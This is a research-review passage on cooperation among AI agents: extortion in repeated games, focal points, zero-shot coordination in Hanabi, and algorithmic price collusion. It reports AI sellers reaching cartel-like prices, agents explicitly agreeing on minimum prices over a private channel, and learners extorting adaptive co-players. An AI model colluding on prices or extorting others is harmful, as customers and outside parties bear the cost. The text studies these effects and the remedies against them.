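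These experiments used one small model and games with two possible moves, so they are weak evidence of how well large models could shape each other in conversation. They also depend on a learner that keeps updating its network from its interactions. Freezing the network would stop that kind of shaping, but the second stage of Weis and colleagues' experiment shows that another agent can extort a frozen network that still adapts within an episode.

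### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues propose embedded agents, which regard themselves as part of the world they predict, whereas shaping still treats the co-player as something separate that the agent acts on. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about its environment when it observes something, but an embedded agent has beliefs about entire universes that include the agent itself, and it also updates them when it acts. It can therefore learn about agents that resemble it from its own choices.

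The clearest example is a single prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an AI agent. Under ordinary game theory, each copy should defect, because its choice can't cause the other's and defection scores more whatever the other does. An embedded agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice, so it compares 3 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Evidential decision theory holds that an agent should consider what its choice reveals about the other's choice, while causal decision theory holds that it should consider only what its choice causes. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential view, partly because it allows more cooperation and partly because it fits how today's models make predictions.

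An agent can have reason to cooperate even if it is unsure that its co-player is similar. Suppose it thinks the co-player is a copy with probability s, and that a co-player that isn't a copy will cooperate half the time. Under evidential reasoning, cooperating is worth 3s + 1.5(1 − s) and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above about 0.43. An agent that overestimates s can be exploited.

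Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an embedded agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its predictions of itself and of others converge on what happens. A group of such agents comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Reaching an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

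They also construct a set of possible universes that contains every computable one and satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. Agents that reason over this set have theory of mind of infinite order, because their predictions of each other are consistent at every level of nesting. The agents initially assign higher probability to simpler universes. A universe in which two agents share part of their program takes less information to describe than one in which they have nothing in common, so the agents begin with some expectation that others will resemble them.

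The theory assumes unlimited computation, and its agents must give every possible history a nonzero probability. PPI is a rough practical version of an embedded agent, since it predicts its own actions along with everything else. However, Weis and colleagues' A2C agents also learned to cooperate without predicting themselves in this way, so that experiment is not evidence that self-prediction makes agents cooperate.

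### Would the cooperation survive unequal power?

Mutual extortion leads to cooperation because each agent can reduce the other's payoff from defecting. Weis and colleagues gave both learners the same payoffs, kind of network and training, so they did not test what happens when one agent is much stronger. But the second stage of their experiment was an extreme case of inequality, in which one agent could learn to shape the other, which could only adapt, and the result was extortion. The language model experiments had the same imbalance, and the weaker side did even worse.

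Unequal payoffs could have a similar effect even if both agents were equally good at shaping. Suppose the weaker agent threatens to defect forever if the stronger one defects even once. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the stronger agent earns 30 points by cooperating and only 14 by defecting, so the threat deters it. But suppose the stronger agent has other sources of income and gets 2.9 points per round from mutual defection instead of 1. Defecting then earns it 31.1 points, so the threat fails, although mutual cooperation would still give it slightly more per round than mutual defection.

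Cooperation that rests only on mutual extortion would therefore probably not survive a large difference in power. With a smaller difference, both sides might still cooperate, but on terms that favour the stronger one. The weaker agent has no easy defence. If it stops adapting, nobody can extort it through its adaptation, but the experiments that ended in mutual defection suggest it may also lose the pressure that leads agents to cooperate.

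## Coordinating without messages

Two agents that both want to cooperate can still fail because neither knows how the other will go about it. Suppose each must name a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize only if the numbers match. Every number works equally well, and if both agents choose at random, they will match only 1% of the time. A single message would solve the problem. Without one, agents can look for an option that stands out to both of them, read each other's actions as signals, or rely on being so similar that they make the same choice.

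### Focal points

People do better than chance in this game because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026). The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. They stand out, so agents who cannot communicate expect each other to choose them, even though the payoffs give no reason to prefer 50 to 37.

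Theorists have two main explanations of how people use focal points. In a cognitive hierarchy, an order-0 player picks whatever comes to mind first, an order-1 player expects this and picks the same thing, and so on. In team reasoning, each player asks what "we" should do, instead of what "I" should do given what I expect from you. Each player looks for the rule that would serve them both best if both followed it, and then follows it.

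*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that shows why the difference matters. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. An order-1 player who expects its partner to pull at random values each of the nine at 0.1 and the tenth at 0.09, so it pulls one of the nine. An order-2 player expects its partner to do this, so it has even less reason to pull the tenth. However deeply the players reason this way, they choose among nine identical levers, match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Players using team reasoning would notice that no rule can single out one of the nine, while the rule "pull the odd one out" earns both of them 0.9.

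Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested whether team reasoning or cognitive hierarchies better explain how people in Amsterdam and Nottingham coordinate without messages. In 2010 they reported that one experiment supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchies, so people seem to use both.

Researchers measure success in such games with the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players made the same choice:

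coordination index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is how many of them chose option j. In a large group, this is simply the sum of the squared shares. If 40%, 30% and 30% of players choose three different numbers, two of them match 34% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09). Whether that is a good result depends on how many options they had, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. A score of 1 then means no better than chance. With only three numbers to choose from, these players score 1.02, but with a hundred they score 34.

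### How well language models find focal points

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the multiple-choice questions from the two human experiments, 14 from each city. They used three instructions. In "pick", the player only had to give an answer. In "guess", the player had to say what another participant would answer, and in "coordinate", the player had to try to match a partner. The main comparison with people used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

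Under the "pick" instruction, the models matched each other more often than people did. Since nobody was trying to match, this shows only that the models' answers varied less, not that they used theory of mind. Their lead shrank when the instructions mentioned another player. They still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. People often chose options with a cultural or personal meaning, while the models tended to choose options in the middle of a range or rely on the order of the list.

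Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, which can reason at low, medium or high effort, sometimes coordinated worse at higher effort. It often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so picking the first option could easily lead two players to different answers.

Asking the models to choose what would stand out most to people, or to consider a list of features that make options stand out, made little difference. But when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, the models matched or beat the human results in both sets of questions. Evidently they had useful cultural knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. The researchers told the models which kind of knowledge to use, whereas an agent in a new situation has to work out which kind its partner will use.

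Aharon and colleagues also used a game with partly conflicting interests, the Bargaining Table. Two players divide several disks, each worth some points. For each disk, both players simultaneously choose who should get it. If they agree, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Five disks can be divided in 32 ways without a dispute, and each division is a Nash equilibrium, even if one player gets everything, because claiming a disk that the other player also claims only loses points. The players prefer different equilibria, but both want to avoid disputes.

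Distance can serve as a focal point here, since each disk can go to the nearer player. GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that follows this rule. Paired with the recorded choices of human players, it earned 28.5 points on average and the people earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also earned 28.5, but its partners earned only 18.8. Telling the larger model to be greedy lowered its average to 27.3, while telling it to cooperate raised it to 29.1. More reasoning again brought no clear benefit.

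### What a hint implies in Hanabi

In these games the players choose at the same time, so neither can learn from the other's action. When players take turns, an action can also serve as a signal. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test of making and reading such signals. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each successful play earns a point, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or spend one of a few shared tokens to give a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game.

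Suppose that at the start of a game, when only 1s are playable, a player's partner uses a scarce token to tell her that one of her cards is green. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so, leaving aside the cards she can see, hers is playable with probability 0.3. But her partner presumably had a reason for giving this hint. If he would give it with probability 0.6 when the card is a 1 and 0.1 when it is not, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the card is playable to 0.72 (0.18 out of 0.25). This update is an example of inverse planning, because she infers what the card is likely to be from her partner's choice to give the hint.

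*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the colour named in a hint grounded information, because it is true whatever the partner was thinking. "Green means playable" is a convention, which works only if both players use it. Players can build further conventions on this one. If everyone knows that a hinted card is playable, a player who doesn't play it may be signalling that something else is more urgent.

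### Private conventions and cross-play

Developers usually train agents for such games through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works very well in Hanabi as long as the agents keep the same partners, but they tend to develop private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the leftmost card, whatever its colour.

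Such a code can start by accident. Early in training, an agent may hint blue slightly more often when its partner's leftmost card is playable. The partner then scores higher by playing that card after a blue hint, which makes the hint more useful, so both habits grow stronger. In another training run, a different accident may give the same hint a different meaning. The score depends only on whether the two players use the same code, so self-play does not favor a code that a stranger could guess.

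Cross-play tests agents with partners they were not trained with, and it can expose a failure to coordinate. In a 2020 study by Hu and colleagues, agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

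### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play as a remedy, which makes such accidents useless during training. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave it unchanged. For example, the nine levers worth 1 point in the lever game are interchangeable, as are the colours in Hanabi. Other-play shuffles these labels separately for each partner in every training game.

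Suppose an agent has learned to pull lever 3. After shuffling, its partner's "lever 3" is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the two match one time in nine. If both pull the lever that pays 0.9, they always match, because its payoff still identifies it after shuffling. The agents therefore learn to pull that lever, as players who used team reasoning would. Self-play agents never choose it, since they can earn a full point by settling on any of the other nine.

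In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 on its own, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. The best other-play agent also did better than a self-play agent with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

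Other-play requires someone to specify the symmetries, and it does not prevent agents from inventing codes that do not depend on the shuffled labels. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code still worked after the colours were shuffled because it treated them all alike.

### Off-belief learning

A year later, Hu and colleagues addressed arbitrary conventions more directly. In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but plans on the assumption that the partner will act sensibly from now on. A random partner would hint green equally often whether or not the card was playable. The player in the earlier example would therefore learn only the card's colour and keep her estimate at 0.3. She would still give useful hints, because she expects her partner to use the information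 well.

The researchers illustrated this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob must guess which it is. They share 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side with no penalty, remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for a 1-point reward. Bob can decline to guess for a 0.5-point reward.

If Alice and Bob had agreed on what the light means, they could earn 10 every time. Without an agreement, Bob learns nothing from the light and would earn 0 on average by guessing, so he should decline and take 0.5. Alice's best choice is to remove the wall, because Bob then guesses correctly and they earn 10 − 5 = 5. Agents that used off-belief learning found this solution. Self-play agents invented codes for the light, earning 10 with about half of their new partners and losing 10 with the rest. An agent that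 planned a best response to a completely random Bob ended the game, because such a Bob would make poor use of what he saw.

Developers can repeat the method to bring some inference back. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 agent, a level-3 agent interprets them as those of a level-2 agent, and so on. These levels differ from orders of theory of mind, because an agent at any level expects its partner to play at that same level from now on. In principle each level has only one solution, so agents trained separately should end up with the same strategy. The average scores in two-player Hanabi were close to this ideal:

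| Training method | With training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the extra prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The top three rows come from the earlier study, which used different networks, so small differences mean little. When playing with a program that imitated human players, level-4 agents scored 16.76 and other-play agents scored 8.55 in the same tests.

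Ordinary reasoning by levels can also work in Hanabi. It failed in the 2020 study, but in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues obtained competitive cross-play scores by training all the levels at the same time instead of one after another.

### Language models at the Hanabi table

Language models have not practised Hanabi millions of times with one partner, so they have had less opportunity to develop private codes. They have also read a great deal of human writing, which may give them a shared idea of what a sensible hint is. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them in games with two to five players, using three kinds of prompt named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

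- Watson gave the model the state of the game and little else.
- Sherlock added strategic advice, a request to estimate probabilities, and a list of what each card could still be, which a program worked out from earlier hints.
- Mycroft left these deductions to the model, which wrote notes for itself and received them back on its next turn.

The best models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and the strongest specialised programs score more than 23. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team that lost all its lives keep its points, while most researchers who study specialised programs score such a game as zero.

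Some of the difficulty was in keeping track of the game. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower under Mycroft, where models had to make their own deductions, than under Sherlock, and o3 scored 1.2 points lower. An agent that has forgotten what its partner knows cannot interpret the partner's hints well, even if its theory of mind is good.

Mixing different models did not cause the collapse seen in self-play agents. Under Mycroft, all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini among o4-mini players scored in between, and in teams of five, the single Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points. This result is encouraging but covers only one pair of models.

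Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, by rewarding it for choosing moves that another language model had rated highly. This raised its score with the Sherlock prompt by 7.5 points, or 156%, to within about 3 points of o4-mini's. Training it to imitate stronger models had raised its score by only 21%.

### When newer models follow different conventions

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simple games, where the cause of a failure is easier to find. In one of them, the cat-and-dog game, the models were told they would be playing with unfamiliar partners, but pairs of different models still scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees.

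In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that neither code was inherently preferable. It still decided that light on usually means cat, and used the light rather than give up 5 points for certainty. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that the natural meaning was dog and guessed dog, without considering the option to decline. When models wrote programs to play the game, many programs paired "cat" with "on" by putting both first in a list. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is no safer, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

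More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B usually found the right solution, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Thinking harder made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2. In a small version of Hanabi, too, most failures came from conventions that only one player was following. Typically, the player receiving a hint assumed that all hinted cards were meant to be played, but the player giving it did not share that assumption.

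Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers agree on a short set of general principles and include them in every agent's prompt. In their first version, they told agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could just as well have meant the opposite. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with a copy of itself, then earned 5 points in every cat-and-dog game, up from averages of 4.5 and −0.75.

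### Copies that think alike

Agents built on the same model can sometimes coordinate without reasoning about each other. If two copies receive the same prompt and both always answer 50, they win the number game. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

Similarity between agents makes it easier for them to choose the same option but harder to choose different ones. Suppose two copies independently choose between options A and B, each picking A with probability p. They choose the same option with probability p² + (1 − p)² and different options with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.9, they match 82% of the time and differ 18%. The more predictable the copies are, the more often they match. When they need to differ, the best they can do is toss a coin, which works half the time. Differing is much harder in larger groups: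 if ten copies each pick one of ten jobs at random, they cover all ten jobs less than 0.04% of the time.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 gave theirs the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The coordination index for this name alone is 18 × 17 / (30 × 29), or 35%. That would have been an excellent result in the number game, but branches need different names.

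In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Each tried to get ahead by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The strategy might have worked for a single agent, but it was useless once every agent used it. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Copies could use their similarity to cooperate, as the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues would, but only if they took it into account when choosing. Otherwise, similarity only ensures that they all make the same choice, good or bad. Sellers built on one model may also end up charging the same price, which harms their customers.

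A model may fail to coordinate even with a partner it knows is a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues told models in the cat-and-dog game that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. A model with a consistent idea of what the light naturally means should then have earned 10 points every time. But GPT-5.2, which had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, now did so in only about 5% and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. The two copies had different roles and therefore different prompts, and the model's answers to those prompts were not compatible.

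Agents that must act differently need something to tell them apart. Hayler and colleagues describe two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated because each was trying to let the other go first. This caution works well with human drivers, who tend to go ahead. In one of the simulated tests, two agents had to cross a bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it for too long. Either agent could go first, but one of them had to. The principle of avoiding arbitrary roles raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate on this test from 14% to 30% because each copy waited for the other to start.

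Agents can also converge by copying the choices they see, without needing to know why others made them. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports on experiments by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which agents saw everyone's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again. Most models tended to follow the majority, although nobody had asked them to agree. GPT-4o agents could reach a consensus in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could do so in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

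### Can a theory-of-mind prompt create different roles?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether thinking about others helps similar agents act differently from one another. Ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the sum of their guesses had to equal a hidden target. They could not see each other's guesses and did not know how many agents there were. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

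If ten agents all make the same guess, their sum is a multiple of ten, so they can't reach a target of 304. Guesses of 30 add up to 300, which is too low, and guesses of 31 add up to 310, which is too high. Agents that all adjust together can alternate between the two indefinitely. To succeed, some agents must change their guesses while others hold steady, and human groups solve the problem by developing these roles. In preliminary experiments with language models, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half. Each additional agent reduced the odds by about 8%.

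Riedl then compared three prompts, using 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each. The plain prompt explained only the game. The second also gave every agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction for each agent to think about what the other agents might do and how its own actions would affect the group.

With personas, more groups contained agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or changed their guesses at different rates. The theory-of-mind instruction increased the number of such groups further. The current guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only when agents received this instruction. This suggests that the agents' behaviour had become more stable and better connected.

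However, the groups were not significantly more successful. A further analysis suggested that the instruction might have helped indirectly by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but the estimated effect was small and not quite statistically significant. Three agents' guesses also predicted the next error no better than those of the best pair among them, so there was no sign of a more complex division of labour. Riedl did not test the instruction without personas, and it may work only when agents already differ a little.

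Other models had trouble with this kind of reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to escape the back-and-forth pattern. Qwen3, which reasons at length, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to work out what the others were thinking. With the plain prompt, the small model that Ramesh and colleagues had trained on Hanabi won about 72% of games, compared with 61% for its original version. Practice at cooperating seems to have helped more than advice to think about others, though the two studies used different models.

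### How much theory of mind is necessary

Copies of an agent can make matching choices without theory of mind if they face the same prompt. Agents that share a culture need very little of it to coordinate on a focal point, because each can choose what stands out to itself and will often match its partner. This fails when the partner notices different things, as the models' results on the Nottingham questions show.

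Hanabi scores give a rough measure of how much agents gain by inferring why their partner acted. In off-belief learning, level-1 agents make no such inferences but still score 20.85 out of 25 in cross-play, while level-4 agents make them and score 23.76. The inferences therefore add about 3 points. But even level-1 agents use a simple form of theory of mind, because they have to anticipate that their partner will understand a fact and use it well.

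Language models may need such inferences more because their play is weaker in other ways. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to explain their own hints, predict how partners would interpret them, and say what they thought their partners' hints meant. Another language model graded the answers. Game score correlated at 0.76 with skill at interpreting partners' hints and at 0.58 with skill at predicting partners' interpretations. These correlations do not show that theory of mind caused the higher scores, because more capable models may do better at everything.

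An agent needs theory of mind most when its partner is unfamiliar and they have no shared convention. In the cat-and-dog game, it only has to realise that its partner may prefer the other code, without working out which one the partner prefers. Several advanced models failed to act on this. Developers can give agents a general rule against arbitrary conventions, but the rule hurts performance when the agents have time to learn each other's habits. Hayler and colleagues also ran a similar game over ten rounds, in which two agents can establish a code early and keep using it. Without the rule, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8. With the rule, both took the safe option in every round and earned 50.

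## Silent coordination against outsiders

Agents that can coordinate without messages can also do so in ways that harm outsiders. Two shops selling the same product may both keep their prices high without discussing it, so their customers pay more. Tacit collusion is coordination among competitors that harms outsiders and involves no explicit agreement. Competition law has trouble with it because the law mostly targets explicit agreements.

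### When the threat of a price war is enough

Economists usually study silent coordination with the repeated Bertrand game, in which sellers set their prices simultaneously in each round. Suppose n sellers offer identical products at the same cost. Customers buy from the cheapest seller and split equally if prices tie. In a single round, competition pushes the price down to cost, because at any higher price a seller could take the whole market by charging slightly less.

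If the game goes on indefinitely, the sellers can do better. Let Π be the profit per round that a monopolist would make. Each seller charges the monopoly price and earns Π/n, but plans to charge only its cost forever once anyone undercuts. A seller that undercuts by a penny then earns almost all of Π once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ, undercutting does not pay if

(Π/n) / (1 − γ) ≥ Π, which means γ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

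To keep prices high, two sellers need a discount factor γ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. If Π is 100 and γ is 0.9, each of two sellers earns 500 by keeping its price high and only 100 by undercutting. Each of twenty sellers would earn only 50 by keeping its price high, so it would undercut to earn 100.

The threat is credible because once all sellers price at cost, none gains by raising its price alone. The price war doesn't have to last forever. With two sellers and γ = 0.9, undercutting gains a seller 50 immediately, but a two-round war then costs it 85.5.

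Sellers also have to notice the undercutting. If they notice it one round late, the undercutter collects the whole profit for two rounds, and the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. The same threat can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price, so sellers also need something like a focal point to choose one.

### High prices without a model of anyone's mind

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that very simple programs can end up with high prices. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a table of how profitable each of 15 prices had been after every combination of the previous round's prices. It mostly chose the price with the best record, sometimes tried a random one, and updated the table. The programs treated the rival's last price like any other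 fact about the situation, so they were order-0 agents.

Once their behaviour had settled, two such programs earned about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would make compared with normal competition. Three programs earned 64% and four earned 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a round, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. So neither high prices nor even a reaction that looks like punishment proves that a program has theory of mind.

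The reaction may not have been punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of similar programs and found that one program also cut its price when the other was forced to raise its own. A single-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the best long-term plan against the partner would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had never tried such a plan. In five pairs that trained until their behaviour was stable, the possible gain was still 10.4%.

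Other learning algorithms may work differently. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studies a newer kind whose only inputs are market prices and its own profits, and reports that its successful runs did involve punishments that discourage undercutting.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell slightly different products in a similar market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next round. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

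Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. They rose further when the prompt repeated the goal of long-run profit than when it mentioned that lowering the price increases sales. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average.

Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war contributed by going back to earlier points in the games and replacing GPT-4's plan with a sentence about avoiding one. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agent's expectations of its rival therefore affected its price, but the effect was small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

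Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether such sellers would punish undercutting. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's next price in the original and the copy. A seller maximizing only its current profit would also match part of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. Fish and colleagues had cited a correlation between one seller's price and its rival's previous price as evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same correlation in a model they had told to care only about the current round, so it had no reason to punish.

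Of nine prompted agents, only GPT-5.2 punished forced price cuts, matching them almost exactly, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. The eight sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling at round 100 in two of them, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Training against tit-for-tat taught it to keep its price high, but two copies of that agent didn't respond to each other's price cuts, so undercutting would have been profitable. Training against a rival that often undercut taught it to match cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of that agent kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable. The two kinds of pair charged about the same price and earned about the same profit, so an observer who saw only prices couldn't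 have told them apart.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much the result depends on the sellers being alike. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. "Patient" sellers had a discount factor of 0.95.

| Sellers | Price above 1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two models that care only about the current round | About 0% |
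| One of each | 10% |
| Two patient models, one of which cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Five sellers never settled on a stable common price. With identical products, a discount factor of 0.95 would be enough to sustain collusion among up to twenty sellers, so the five probably had trouble coordinating rather than too little incentive to do so. The 3% figure also makes the market look more competitive than it was, because 1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for five would be about 1.31 under the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues.

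*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes another form of collusion, in which language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided up the market between them.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a Bertrand experiment with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost and each sought their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. Without a direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

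Anthropic describes both results as collusion and links them to similar agents' tendency to act alike. The private agreement is the clearer case, though it is explicit rather than tacit. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition, and Anthropic does not report how high the prices were.

### What modelling the rivals might add

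Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, asserts that agents collude more easily if they model their competitors, but does not test this. A direct test would compare sellers that model their competitors with otherwise identical sellers that don't. None of these pricing experiments did that, so the evidence on how theory of mind affects collusion is indirect.

Sellers that model their rivals might agree on a high price faster. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle (about 850,000 with one common choice of settings), while Keppo and colleagues' two patient language models needed 195. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about pricing, which alone could explain much of the difference.

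Such sellers might also recover better after a rival undercuts them. An agent that understood why a rival had cut its price could forgive a mistake or a clearance sale and punish only real attempts to take the market. Researchers have tested how sellers respond to forced price cuts, but not whether understanding the motive helps them restore high prices. Q-learning programs recover without any such understanding. Tran and Yu's price-matching agents recovered poorly, and most of a forced cut remained eight rounds later.

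The difference is clearest with unfamiliar partners. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs scored 0.67 with their training partners but only 0.13 with strangers when they could no longer learn. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, programs that kept learning regained most of their extra profit with new partners in less than a tenth of the original training time.

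Language models manage this without practising together. Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, and prices still stayed above the competitive level. In Keppo and colleagues' study, a larger and a smaller model did nearly as well as two equal ones, with the larger leading and the smaller following. Collusion can therefore survive a change of partner, but these partners were all language models with much the same background, and they may simply have shared ideas about sensible prices. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, it tried to keep prices stable, but the program did not respond.

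### Why the same ability serves partners and colluders

Two competing sellers are in much the same position as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where charging a high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. An agent that can predict that its partner will return a favour can also predict that its rival will match a price rise. Customers' losses don't count in either seller's payoffs, so the sellers have no reason to treat collusion differently from useful cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the difficulty of separating the two the boundary problem. Building agents without theory of mind would not solve it, because Q-learning programs, which have no theory of mind, can also keep prices high.

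### Which remedies act on which step

To collude, sellers have to settle on a high price, notice when someone undercuts it, and respond in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable.

Some remedies make it harder to settle on a price. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they were not committed to. Closing private channels between agents prevents explicit agreements, although Anthropic's agents still matched prices without an explicit agreement. Using varied models can also help, depending on how they differ. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, differences in patience or in the type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in size hardly did. GPT-5-mini also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, but a company that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction.

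Other market rules make undercutting harder to notice. In a sealed-bid auction, a seller can make a lower offer without its rivals seeing it in time to react. Limiting what sellers know about each other's prices has a similar effect, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding one seller's price history from the other was enough. Ordinary shops can't easily hide their prices from rivals, because customers need to see them.

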